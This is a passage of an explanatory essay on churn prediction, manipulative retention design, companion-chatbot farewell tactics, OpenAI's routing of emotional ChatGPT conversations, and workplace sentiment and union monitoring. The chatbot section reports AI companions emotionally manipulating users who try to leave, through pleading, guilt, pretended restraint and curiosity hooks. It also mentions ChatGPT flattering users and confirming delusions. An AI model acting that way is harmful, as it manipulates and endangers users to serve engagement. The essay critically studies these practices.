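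The researchers used these results to decide who should get future discounts. Their software would have given one to 21% of subscribers. It often chose people at the highest risk of leaving, but it chose some people at very low risk even more often. In July 2019 the researchers tested six options, ranging from a thank-you email to a larger discount, on 5,688 subscribers. The two smallest discounts, which cut the price to $5.99 for four or eight weeks, reduced departures the most. The researchers estimate that their approach would bring the newspaper $4–5 million over three years from both experiments combined.

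The choice of measure mattered here too. When the software chose which subscribers got a discount to maximise revenue in the first one to six months, it did not do detectably better than giving nobody a discount. It did better when it used reading habits and revenue from the first six months to predict revenue over 18 months. Part of the reason may be that the discount ended after eight weeks, so early results did not show how subscribers would react when the price went back up.

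A discount can address a customer's reason for leaving if the reason is price. It doesn't fix the problem for a reader who is unhappy with the newspaper's sports coverage, though she may tolerate the coverage for longer at $5.99. Uplift targeting also gives a company a reason to withhold discounts from its most loyal customers, because they would stay anyway. Someone who dislikes the price but would never cancel keeps paying it in full. Customers can learn that threatening to leave saves them more money than explaining what is wrong.

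### Arranging matches to keep players

Customers can see a discount and decide whether to accept it, but a company can also change the product itself without telling them. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017), including researchers at the game company Electronic Arts, proposed a way to do this in *EOMM* ("engagement optimised matchmaking").

Online games usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a fair match. *EOMM* instead proposes pairing players to minimize churn. For every possible pair, software predicts who will win and how likely each player is to stop playing afterwards, given her recent results. It adds the two players' risks of quitting, then pairs everyone who is waiting so that the total risk is as low as possible.

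If a player has lost several matches and will probably quit after another loss, the system can try to keep her playing by giving her a weaker opponent who will probably lose but is likely to keep playing anyway. Chen and colleagues showed mathematically that pairing players of equal skill keeps the most people playing only if a simplified assumption about how results affect them holds. In simulations based on data from an Electronic Arts game, their method kept more people playing than skill-based matching did.

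A simulation doesn't show that Electronic Arts used the method in a live game. The method also isn't necessarily bad for players. A beginner who has lost ten matches may be glad of an easier one, and ordinary skill-based matching also chooses opponents without players seeing how. But players use their results to judge how good they are and whether they are improving. A player who wins because the system predicted that she was about to quit may take the win as a sign of progress, and she has no way to tell whether it is. The same software could also arrange matches to increase spending if the company set that as its goal.

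A customer offered a discount knows what the company is giving her to stay, whereas a player in a game with hidden matchmaking may continue because the company has given her a false impression. The company could reduce this problem by telling players that it sometimes arranges easier matches after a series of losses, and letting them choose strictly equal ones instead.

### Making cancellation difficult

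A company can also reduce departures by making it hard to leave. In the best-known case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery, video and other benefits. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their proper consent and had deliberately made cancelling complicated.

According to the FTC's complaint, customers could join Prime with one or two clicks, but cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages with 15 options. The pages showed customers the benefits they would lose and other ways to pay before they could finish. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", the name of Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced Iliad. Amazon simplified the process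 shortly before the FTC sued.

If a system measures only whether customers leave, a 14% fall in cancellations counts as a success, whatever the cause. In a churn model's training data, a subscriber who gave up on the third page of the cancellation process has the same label as one who changed her mind because she liked the service. Software trained on these labels could learn that obstructing cancellations is an effective way to keep customers. Companion chatbots that plead with users to stay when they say goodbye pose a similar problem.

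Amazon denied breaking the law and said it made joining and cancelling clear and simple. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had violated a 2010 law on online subscriptions by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. The two sides settled for $2.5 billion later that month, just after the trial on the remaining claims began. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, refund $1.5 billion to customers, and provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The FTC estimated that 35 million customers were affected. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, and because of the settlement the court never decided whether the old cancellation process was illegal.

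The FTC had also tried to set a general standard with its "click-to-cancel" rule, adopted in October 2024, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. An earlier draft would also have barred companies from presenting offers to customers who were cancelling unless the customers first agreed to hear them, but the FTC dropped this from the final version. Such offers can be useful, for instance when someone who wants to cancel a gym membership because of an injury learns that she can pause it, but they can also make cancelling harder.

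A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with its main requirements. The court objected to the FTC's procedure because the agency had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, which the law requires for rules that affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. In December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition from consumer groups to restart the process, which had taken five years the first time.

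The 2010 law used against Amazon still applies, and it requires a "simple" way to stop recurring charges but does not define "simple" in detail. Some states are more specific. Under California rules that took effect in July 2025, a company may show an offer to a customer who is cancelling online, but must also show a prominent button that lets her finish cancelling.

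## Chatbots that respond to a user's distress, anger or wish to leave

Chatbot users often say goodbye before they leave, whereas a newspaper has to predict which subscribers will leave. Users also tell chatbots when they are sad or angry. A company can make its chatbot respond to these signals to keep users or to protect them. Companion apps have pressed departing users to stay, and OpenAI has moved emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model because it considered that model safer.

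### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. On three services, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to give a company a chance to respond before they leave.

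The researchers then audited six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, they had GPT-4o play a user for four messages, sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's reply. All 1,200 farewells were therefore simulated, although the researchers describe them as real.

Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, gave no manipulative replies. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate for all six apps is 31%.

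The manipulative replies used six tactics, and the researchers later tested five of them in experiments.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages people sent after the reply | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming that leaving will hurt the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
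| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| None (neutral reply) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |

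The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The message counts come from an experiment with 1,161 American adults. The researchers published their planned analysis in advance. Participants talked to the study's chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. Those who received the hint stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times as much engagement, but people who got the neutral reply wrote almost nothing, so even three or four messages are a large multiple.

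Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave, though a company that measured only engagement would count them as successes. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent another message, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Many were polite, including one who suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST" after the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm.

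Questionnaire answers suggested that curiosity helped explain why the hint worked, and that anger helped explain why people wrote more after every tactic, although it did not make them stay longer. Enjoyment explained none of the extra messages. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

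The ratings in the last column come from 1,137 other people, who read a short exchange from a fictional app. Pleading and pretended restraint made them much more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. The hint had no detectable effect on either, even though it kept people in the conversation longest. A company that removed only the replies that provoked complaints would therefore keep its most effective tactic. These participants reported what they would do after reading one message, so nobody yet knows how the tactics affect whether people actually leave an app over months.

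The audit also can't show that any company intended its chatbot to behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training that rewarded engagement or from an unplanned side effect of training. Character.ai's users create its characters, and the researchers chose popular ones at random, so some possessive replies may come from characters designed to be possessive. The most common tactic also includes remarks that a human friend might make out of politeness. Flourish shows that a developer can avoid these replies. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons, but one app isn't enough to show that commercial pressure caused the others' behaviour.

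### Moving emotional conversations to another model

OpenAI gave user safety as its reason for acting on users' emotions. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to persuade to break them.

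OpenAI began testing automatic model switching in ChatGPT on the last weekend of September 2025. Many of the users who noticed had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a warm style. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of it that April for flattering people too much. After users protested, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, published an explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley said that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that switching happened message by message and was temporary. He added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

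The Decoder pointed out that emotional topics include much more than acute distress. A woman who asks for help with her father's eulogy is writing about an emotional topic but may be in no danger. A subscriber furious that OpenAI has changed her chatbot also writes emotionally, but she is complaining about a product. If the software sends her message to a model that handles distress, she may get sympathy when she wanted the old model back.

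Subscribers also objected to the secrecy and the lack of choice. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and said the menu for choosing a model was now just for show.

In a press release, the #keep4o community, a campaign by GPT-4o's users, made the more serious accusation that OpenAI had taught people to trust the model and then labelled that trust a "psychiatric crisis" to silence criticism. The alleged tactic resembles the Soviet practice of diagnosing dissidents with mental illness, but OpenAI's September announcement describes signs of distress in conversations and makes no claim about its critics' mental health. The complaint is stronger against the later, broader rule, because a classifier for emotional topics will also flag angry criticism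 of OpenAI.

### The protests over GPT-4o

The campaign began before the routing, in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from those nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user mourned a chatbot called Rui and wrote that Rui could not be himself on another model. Another called the loss of GPT-4o without notice a huge blow to a creative business. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) studied 150 Japanese and English posts and also found many descriptions of GPT-4o as a trusted partner or "AI boyfriend".

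Lai explains the protest using Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice. Users who thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o could not take it to a competitor, so leaving offered them nothing and they protested instead. Lai also found that posts about losing a choice were more likely than other posts to demand rights or consent (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% demanded rights.

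Part of this link may come from how Lai measured it, because complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate. But the study shows that the protesters had several grievances, including practical ones that a label such as "emotional dependence" would not cover.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time after two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of daily users still relied on it (PiunikaWeb, 2026). That figure understates demand because, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes, only paying subscribers could choose a model by then. Even so, 0.1% of every 100 million daily users is 100,000 people.

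The second protest has not brought the model back. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users or to sell access with a daily limit. By October some supporters were asking only that OpenAI publish the trained model, without its training data or methods, so that others could run it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Users could then leave OpenAI without losing the model. One supporter wrote that eight months of waiting was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

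Software developers have kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this will end on 14 January 2027.

### When a missed case can be fatal

Some people who talk to chatbots are in danger. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, links OpenAI's safety routing to incidents in which ChatGPT had confirmed users' delusions, and to a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage boy after months of conversations with it. *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls* describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had a history of mental illness and used ChatGPT to confirm his belief in a conspiracy against him. He killed his mother and himself in August 2025.

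A system that looked only for dissatisfied users might have missed Soelberg, because people may be pleased with a chatbot that confirms their delusions. He might also have refused an offer to switch to a more sceptical model, and the users who most need such protection may be the most likely to reject it.

False alarms matter less here than they would in a criminal investigation. If a router were as accurate as the threat classifier described earlier, and the messages it was meant to detect were equally rare, it would move about 53 messages needlessly for each one it moved correctly. If each of those 53 users just gets one answer in a tone she dislikes, many people would accept that for a better chance of saving a life. They would be less willing to accept 53 unnecessary calls to the police or to a relative.

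This argument depends on the second model giving better help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The update cut by 65–80% the responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard for helping people in distress. This is evidence that the answers improved by the company's own measure, but it doesn't show that fewer people came to harm. Switching could also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. One user in Lai's study wrote that GPT-4o calmed them down when they were depressed. Such a person might stop confiding in a chatbot whose manner suddenly changed.

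OpenAI also faces critics who think it protects users too little. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the service and found that it failed in five key areas.

### Comparing the two interventions

A companion app that delays a goodbye mainly serves the company, which earns money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. The user seems to gain little, since enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Routing can serve the user if it makes dangerous answers less likely. OpenAI also has its own reasons for routing, including lawsuits and concern for its reputation, but routing can still work despite those motives.

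The companies didn't properly disclose either practice to the people it affected. A companion app user can read the plea but can't tell whether the company designed it to keep her there. OpenAI announced its plan in advance but gave acute distress as its example, and users then had to ask ChatGPT which model was answering. A short notice beside each rerouted answer would have told them without making anyone less safe.

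Someone using a companion app can ignore the plea to stay and close the app, though many participants in the experiment felt obliged to reply first. A ChatGPT subscriber could avoid the routing only by avoiding emotional subjects or leaving the service. OpenAI had good reason not to offer a complete opt-out, because people in danger might use it, but that reason does not extend to every emotional topic. The company could have let adults opt out of the switch for ordinary grief or anger and kept it compulsory for signs of acute danger, the example it first gave.

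### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour if its system has that effect. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

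De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics match the act's description of manipulation. Their experiments support part of that claim, because people stayed after saying they were leaving. But an extra minute of conversation is hardly significant harm, so a regulator would probably need evidence of something worse, such as heavy dependence or large payments. The act doesn't require chatbots to detect emotion. Its separate rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they don't apply to software that analyses only typed words.

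California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. In practice the operator has to detect those thoughts, but not sadness or anger in general. The operator must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

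The law does not specifically forbid chatbots from pleading with adults who say goodbye. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number will be as ambiguous as a count of complaints, because a low figure could mean either that few users were suicidal or that the software failed to detect those who were.

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, go much further in limiting both how chatbots respond when users try to leave and how they influence users' emotions. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service and work assistants are exempt if they do not provide such interaction. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong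 the conversation to keep her there, so most of the tactics in the audit would probably be illegal. Providers also may not flatter users to the point of emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

Under the same rules, if a provider finds that a user is in an extreme emotional state, its chatbot must produce calming content and encourage her to seek help. If she appears to be at risk of suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. The maximum fine is about $30,000, even if a violation has damaged someone's life or health, but the authorities can also shut a service down.

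*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, does not define an extreme emotional state. The rules also forbid chatbots to generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's honour or stirs up conflict between groups. If a user is enraged because local officials have demolished her house, her chatbot may have to calm her down, while its developer has reason to stop it from agreeing with her about the officials. The rules do not order companies to treat political anger as distress, but a cautious company could easily do so.

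*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of China's rules with laws in New York and California. According to the paper, the American laws let adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their wider social relationships.

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's final rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering mental condition. That could direct help to adults like Soelberg, whom protections for minors and the elderly would not cover. It would also require somebody to judge users' mental health, and if companies did so from conversations, a wrong judgement could affect a user well beyond a single message.

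## Monitoring employees for discontent, disloyalty and organising

Unlike chatbot users, who can close the app if they are unhappy, employees usually have to work on systems their employer can read. Employers use these systems to learn what staff dislike and to predict who will resign. Some have used data about staff to estimate where a union might form. In 2025, managers at a US government agency warned employees that software was searching their messages for disloyalty.

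### What employers read and what they learn

*How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (Field, February 2024) described one of the best-known products, which was sold by Aware, an Ohio company, and analysed messages on Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar services. According to Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, the software needed about two weeks of a new client's messages to learn what mood was normal there. It then tracked sentiment and "toxicity" in real time. It might show, for example, that staff over 40 in one region disliked a new policy because of its cost while everyone else approved.

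Schumann said this analytics tool could not name individuals. If a message broke a rule the client had set, such as a ban on violent threats, a separate tool called eDiscovery could give the sender's name to a representative the client had chosen. AstraZeneca told Field that it used eDiscovery but did not track sentiment or toxicity. Delta said it used both tools to gather feedback and keep legal records.

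In an undated sales presentation, Aware offers to analyse every message for sentiment and toxic speech. One of its sample findings is that colleagues are worried about decisions "our CEO is making at the top", which is dissent rather than abuse. The presentation also quotes a customer who didn't want to start "an entire communication plan if no one is actually talking about it". The customer apparently used the software to decide whether a problem needed a response, in this case a message to staff. A product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, explicitly offers to detect "discontent, unrest, and toxicity" in workplace chat.

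Other software estimates each employee's risk of resigning. These attrition scores work like churn scores, but use data such as pay, length of service, changes of manager and sometimes records of when employees enter the building. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey company Qualtrics, recommends combining records of behaviour with survey answers and written comments, because each improves the prediction. In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said its software could predict with 95% accuracy which workers would leave. If about 95% of staff stay anyway, predicting that nobody will leave would be about as accurate.

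Employers can also score whole workplaces. In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, was using a heat map to rate all 510 of its stores by their risk of unionising. Business Insider had seen documents about the map and spoken to at least five people who knew of it, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*. The map used more than two dozen inputs, including staff turnover, "loyalty", racial diversity, calls to a human resources tip line, recorded safety violations and local poverty (Common Dreams, 2020). A forum copy of the original article, *Amazon-owned whole foods tracks employees with heat map tool*, adds that one of the map's three main areas was "team member sentiment" and that the company also logged incidents related to organising.

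Several of these inputs are themselves reasons for discontent. A safety violation or a call to the tip line is a sign that something may be wrong in the store, whether or not anyone there wants a union.

Newer systems monitor more of what employees do. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services uses OpenAI's technology to analyse customer calls and grade staff on more than 50 criteria. Burger King announced a headset assistant called Patty that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). These systems assess how employees treat customers, but a cashier who sounds curt may be exhausted or angry about her shifts.

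At Meta, 26 employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026) reports their claim that the layoffs disproportionately affected people who had taken medical, parental or family leave. *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* (Tilo, 2026) reports Meta's statement that people make its workforce decisions. A federal judge refused to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. The employees do not allege that Meta scored their opinions, but a company that already collects messages and email could add a sentiment score without collecting anything new.

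### One score, several responses

None of these outputs determines what a manager does next.

| Output | Response to the cause | Response to the person or group |
|---|---|---|
| A team's mood has fallen | Reduce an excessive workload | Move the person who complained about it |
| An employee is likely to resign | Correct her pay or change her shifts | Pass her over for promotion because she will probably leave |
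| A message about a manager is "toxic" | Investigate what the manager did | Discipline the author for her tone |
| A store is likely to unionise | Fix its safety violations | Send consultants to argue against a union |

A team's average mood score can favour the wrong response to a complaint. Suppose seven members of a team have a score of 70 out of 100 and the eighth, who has been complaining about weekend work, has a score of 20. The average is about 64. If the manager cuts the workload and everyone's score rises by five points, the average reaches about 69. If he instead moves the employee who complained to another team, it reaches 70 at once. Her new team's average will fall, but that doesn't affect his team's score. A company that rewards managers for their team's mood would pay him slightly more for moving her than for cutting the workload.

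The software usually can't correct the manager's choice because it can't identify what caused the fall. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) reports that sentiment analysis of Slack can detect that a team is unhappier, but not whether the workload, a manager or a reorganisation is to blame. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gave Green the example of turnover rising from 8% to 10%. An employer can't tell whether one bad manager is responsible without asking staff whether they plan to stay, and why.

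Whole Foods described its map as a way to direct "resources" to stores at risk of unionising. Inverse noted that the company did not specify what these resources were. The word could mean extra staff for an overworked store or a campaign against the union.

### How a group figure becomes an individual one

Employers often promise that staff will appear only in averages. That protects people well in a department of 3,000 but poorly in a small team. Suppose a dashboard gives a team of six an average mood of 60. One member goes on leave, and the average for the remaining five is 66. If nobody else's mood has changed, her manager can calculate her score:

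(6 × 60) − (5 × 66) = 30

The employer can hide results for groups of fewer than, say, ten people. But a manager could still work out one person's score by comparing the results for a department of 40 with those for the 39 members who have worked there for less than 20 years. To prevent this, the software has to either hide small groups and also block comparisons that isolate a few people, or add random noise to the results.

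Aware let clients attach each employee's age, location, division, length of service and job function to their messages. A few of these details together may fit only one person. Field cites a study of 1990 census data in which postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told Field that the idea that anonymising or aggregating data is a "magic bullet" for privacy had been debunked. Aggregation still helps when the groups are large and the categories are broad, but the employer controls both.

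### The Environmental Protection Agency

The most serious public allegation of loyalty monitoring concerns the US Environmental Protection Agency. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said Trump appointees had told some of the agency's managers that AI was monitoring staff. It was reportedly looking for language hostile to President Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who led the government's cost-cutting team, DOGE. A third source, familiar with the agency, said, "We have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language." Reuters could not independently confirm that anyone was using AI in this way.

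After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". It did not directly say whether AI was monitoring staff.

*Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, a Guardian report by Berg and Gedeon, describes an employee whose managers had given staff the same warning at a meeting. Berg and Gedeon also obtained an email in which a manager at an association of state water officials wrote that an AI tool was analysing transcripts of the EPA's calls and online meetings. The EPA replied that it was not monitoring or transcribing calls, meetings or calendar entries, but did not mention email or chat. The White House said none of the story was true.

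These accounts are good evidence that officials warned staff about AI monitoring, but much weaker evidence that the software existed, because most of the sources were repeating what somebody had told them. An official who wanted to keep employees quiet could have largely done so with the warning alone.

Three watchdog groups have since requested records that could confirm or refute this. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, asked the EPA and two other bodies who was carrying out the surveillance and what systems they used, and American Oversight asked for communications about the use of AI. In March 2026 PEER (2026), which represents public employees in environmental work, requested any keyword lists, "sentiment markers" and scores for employees' "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment". No published record has yet confirmed that the EPA had such a system. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled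 that the government's personnel office had illegally given DOGE millions of employee records, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The ruling does not show that DOGE scanned messages for disloyalty.

The EPA's treatment of employees who openly criticised its leaders is much better documented. On 30 June 2025 staff published a "declaration of dissent" accusing the administration of disregarding science. Bogardus (2025), in *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter*, used internal emails to reconstruct what followed. On 1 July an official colour-coded 215 names on the letter and found that 160 were current employees. When the organisers removed the names from the internet, another official recovered them from an online archive. By 3 July the agency had put 145 people on leave. It also searched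 signers' work computers and email accounts.

According to a letter by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026), an EPA lawyer told senior officials on 2 July that the declaration was "likely protected speech under the First Amendment" and warned them not to retaliate. The Democrats say the agency dismissed at least 16 signers and suspended many others without pay for two weeks. The EPA says it has zero tolerance for officials who "unlawfully" undermine the administration's agenda, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told Congress he had acted on legal advice. Seven former employees sued for reinstatement in July 2026, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*.

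The emails that Bogardus describes mention no AI. Officials needed only a spreadsheet because these critics had signed their names. But most signers stayed anonymous for fear of retribution, according to Scientific American. Software that reads private messages would be most useful against anonymous critics like these. Unnamed sources told The American Prospect that the EPA had traced some anonymous signers through their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices or connections online.

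### What monitoring does to speech, trust and turnover

Federal staff changed how they talked, whether or not the monitoring software existed. Berg and Gedeon report that State Department employees ran water to mask their conversations. Staff at the US Agency for International Development moved to Signal and WhatsApp after the acting administrator appeared in a private group chat with more than 40 contractors. When critics leave a monitored channel, the mood recorded there can improve even as staff become angrier.

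Experiments show a similar reaction on a smaller scale. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked people to think of ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system appeared to monitor them. All were then told they weren't producing enough ideas. More than 30% of those monitored by AI criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person. In another experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre. They reported a stronger wish to quit when AI rather than a person would evaluate their performance, but this difference disappeared when the purpose was to help them improve. Because the job was imaginary, this result is only weak evidence about real resignations.

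Studies of actual workplaces find that monitoring has small effects on average. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11) and no better performance (r = −0.01). Employees had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. Most of this research covers performance monitoring, such as counting calls or keystrokes, and employees may react more strongly to software that looks for disloyalty.

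Granger distinguishes listening to staff from monitoring them by whether the employer is open about what it is doing and whether staff face consequences for what they say. In his example, a company tells staff before an online meeting that it will look for common themes in their questions, and punishes nobody for what they ask. He also advises employers to act on ordinary surveys before they read chat. Many have yet to do so. Green cites a 2026 survey by Perceptyx, which sells such surveys, in which 71% of employees said their organisation shared survey results but only 51% said that improvements followed.

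### Why employers monitor

Employees may share some of their employer's reasons for reading their messages. Someone whose manager bullies her may be afraid to report it. *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (Dunham, 2026) describes software that examines the conduct of the person with power, and is meant to catch such managers before human resources receives a complaint. A company could also use the software to find victims who might sue, but the company would then have evidence of the bullying and little excuse for ignoring it.

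Threats of violence are another strong case for monitoring, as long as a person reads the message before anyone acts, because most flags for rare events are wrong. Schumann says Aware's models show investigators the context of a flagged message and make no decisions about discipline. Jutta Williams, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, doubts that this is enough, because an employee would struggle to defend herself without seeing all the data behind an accusation.

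Companies also want to stop leaks. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive material after an alleged attempt to record information at OpenAI. Such controls limit what a disloyal employee can take without requiring the company to judge anyone's loyalty. Searching messages for likely leakers is riskier, because an employee preparing to report wrongdoing to a regulator may look much like one selling secrets.

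Early warning of burnout is the most sympathetic reason for monitoring everyone. Fortune reported in March 2026 that JPMorgan had started tracking junior investment bankers' keystrokes, video calls and meetings, saying this was for their well-being. If records of working hours showed that a banker works 90 hours a week, the bank could reduce her work without knowing how she feels about it.

### The law in Europe and the United States

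Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the exception is narrow and does not let employers use such systems to monitor general stress or burnout. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep remains legal.

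The ban probably doesn't cover software that reads only text. The article refers only to inferring emotions, but the act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, and the Commission applies that definition here. A call centre therefore can't use an employee's tone of voice to detect anger, but it could apparently look for anger in a transcript of what she said. A court could still read the article more broadly.

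Text analysis may fall under other rules. The act classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which will require human oversight and notice to the workers. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. Data protection law already limits what employers may collect, and in some countries they must also consult staff representatives.

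The United States has no comparable federal ban. Since 2022, New York has required employers to give staff written notice before monitoring their email or internet use, and Green notes that Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. Whether these laws cover a Slack analysis tool depends on what the tool collects.

The federal National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, even if they have no union. Employers may notice organising that happens openly in front of them, but they generally may not spy on organisers or give staff the impression that they are doing so. The Act can protect a group chat about unfair shifts even if a classifier labels it "toxic".

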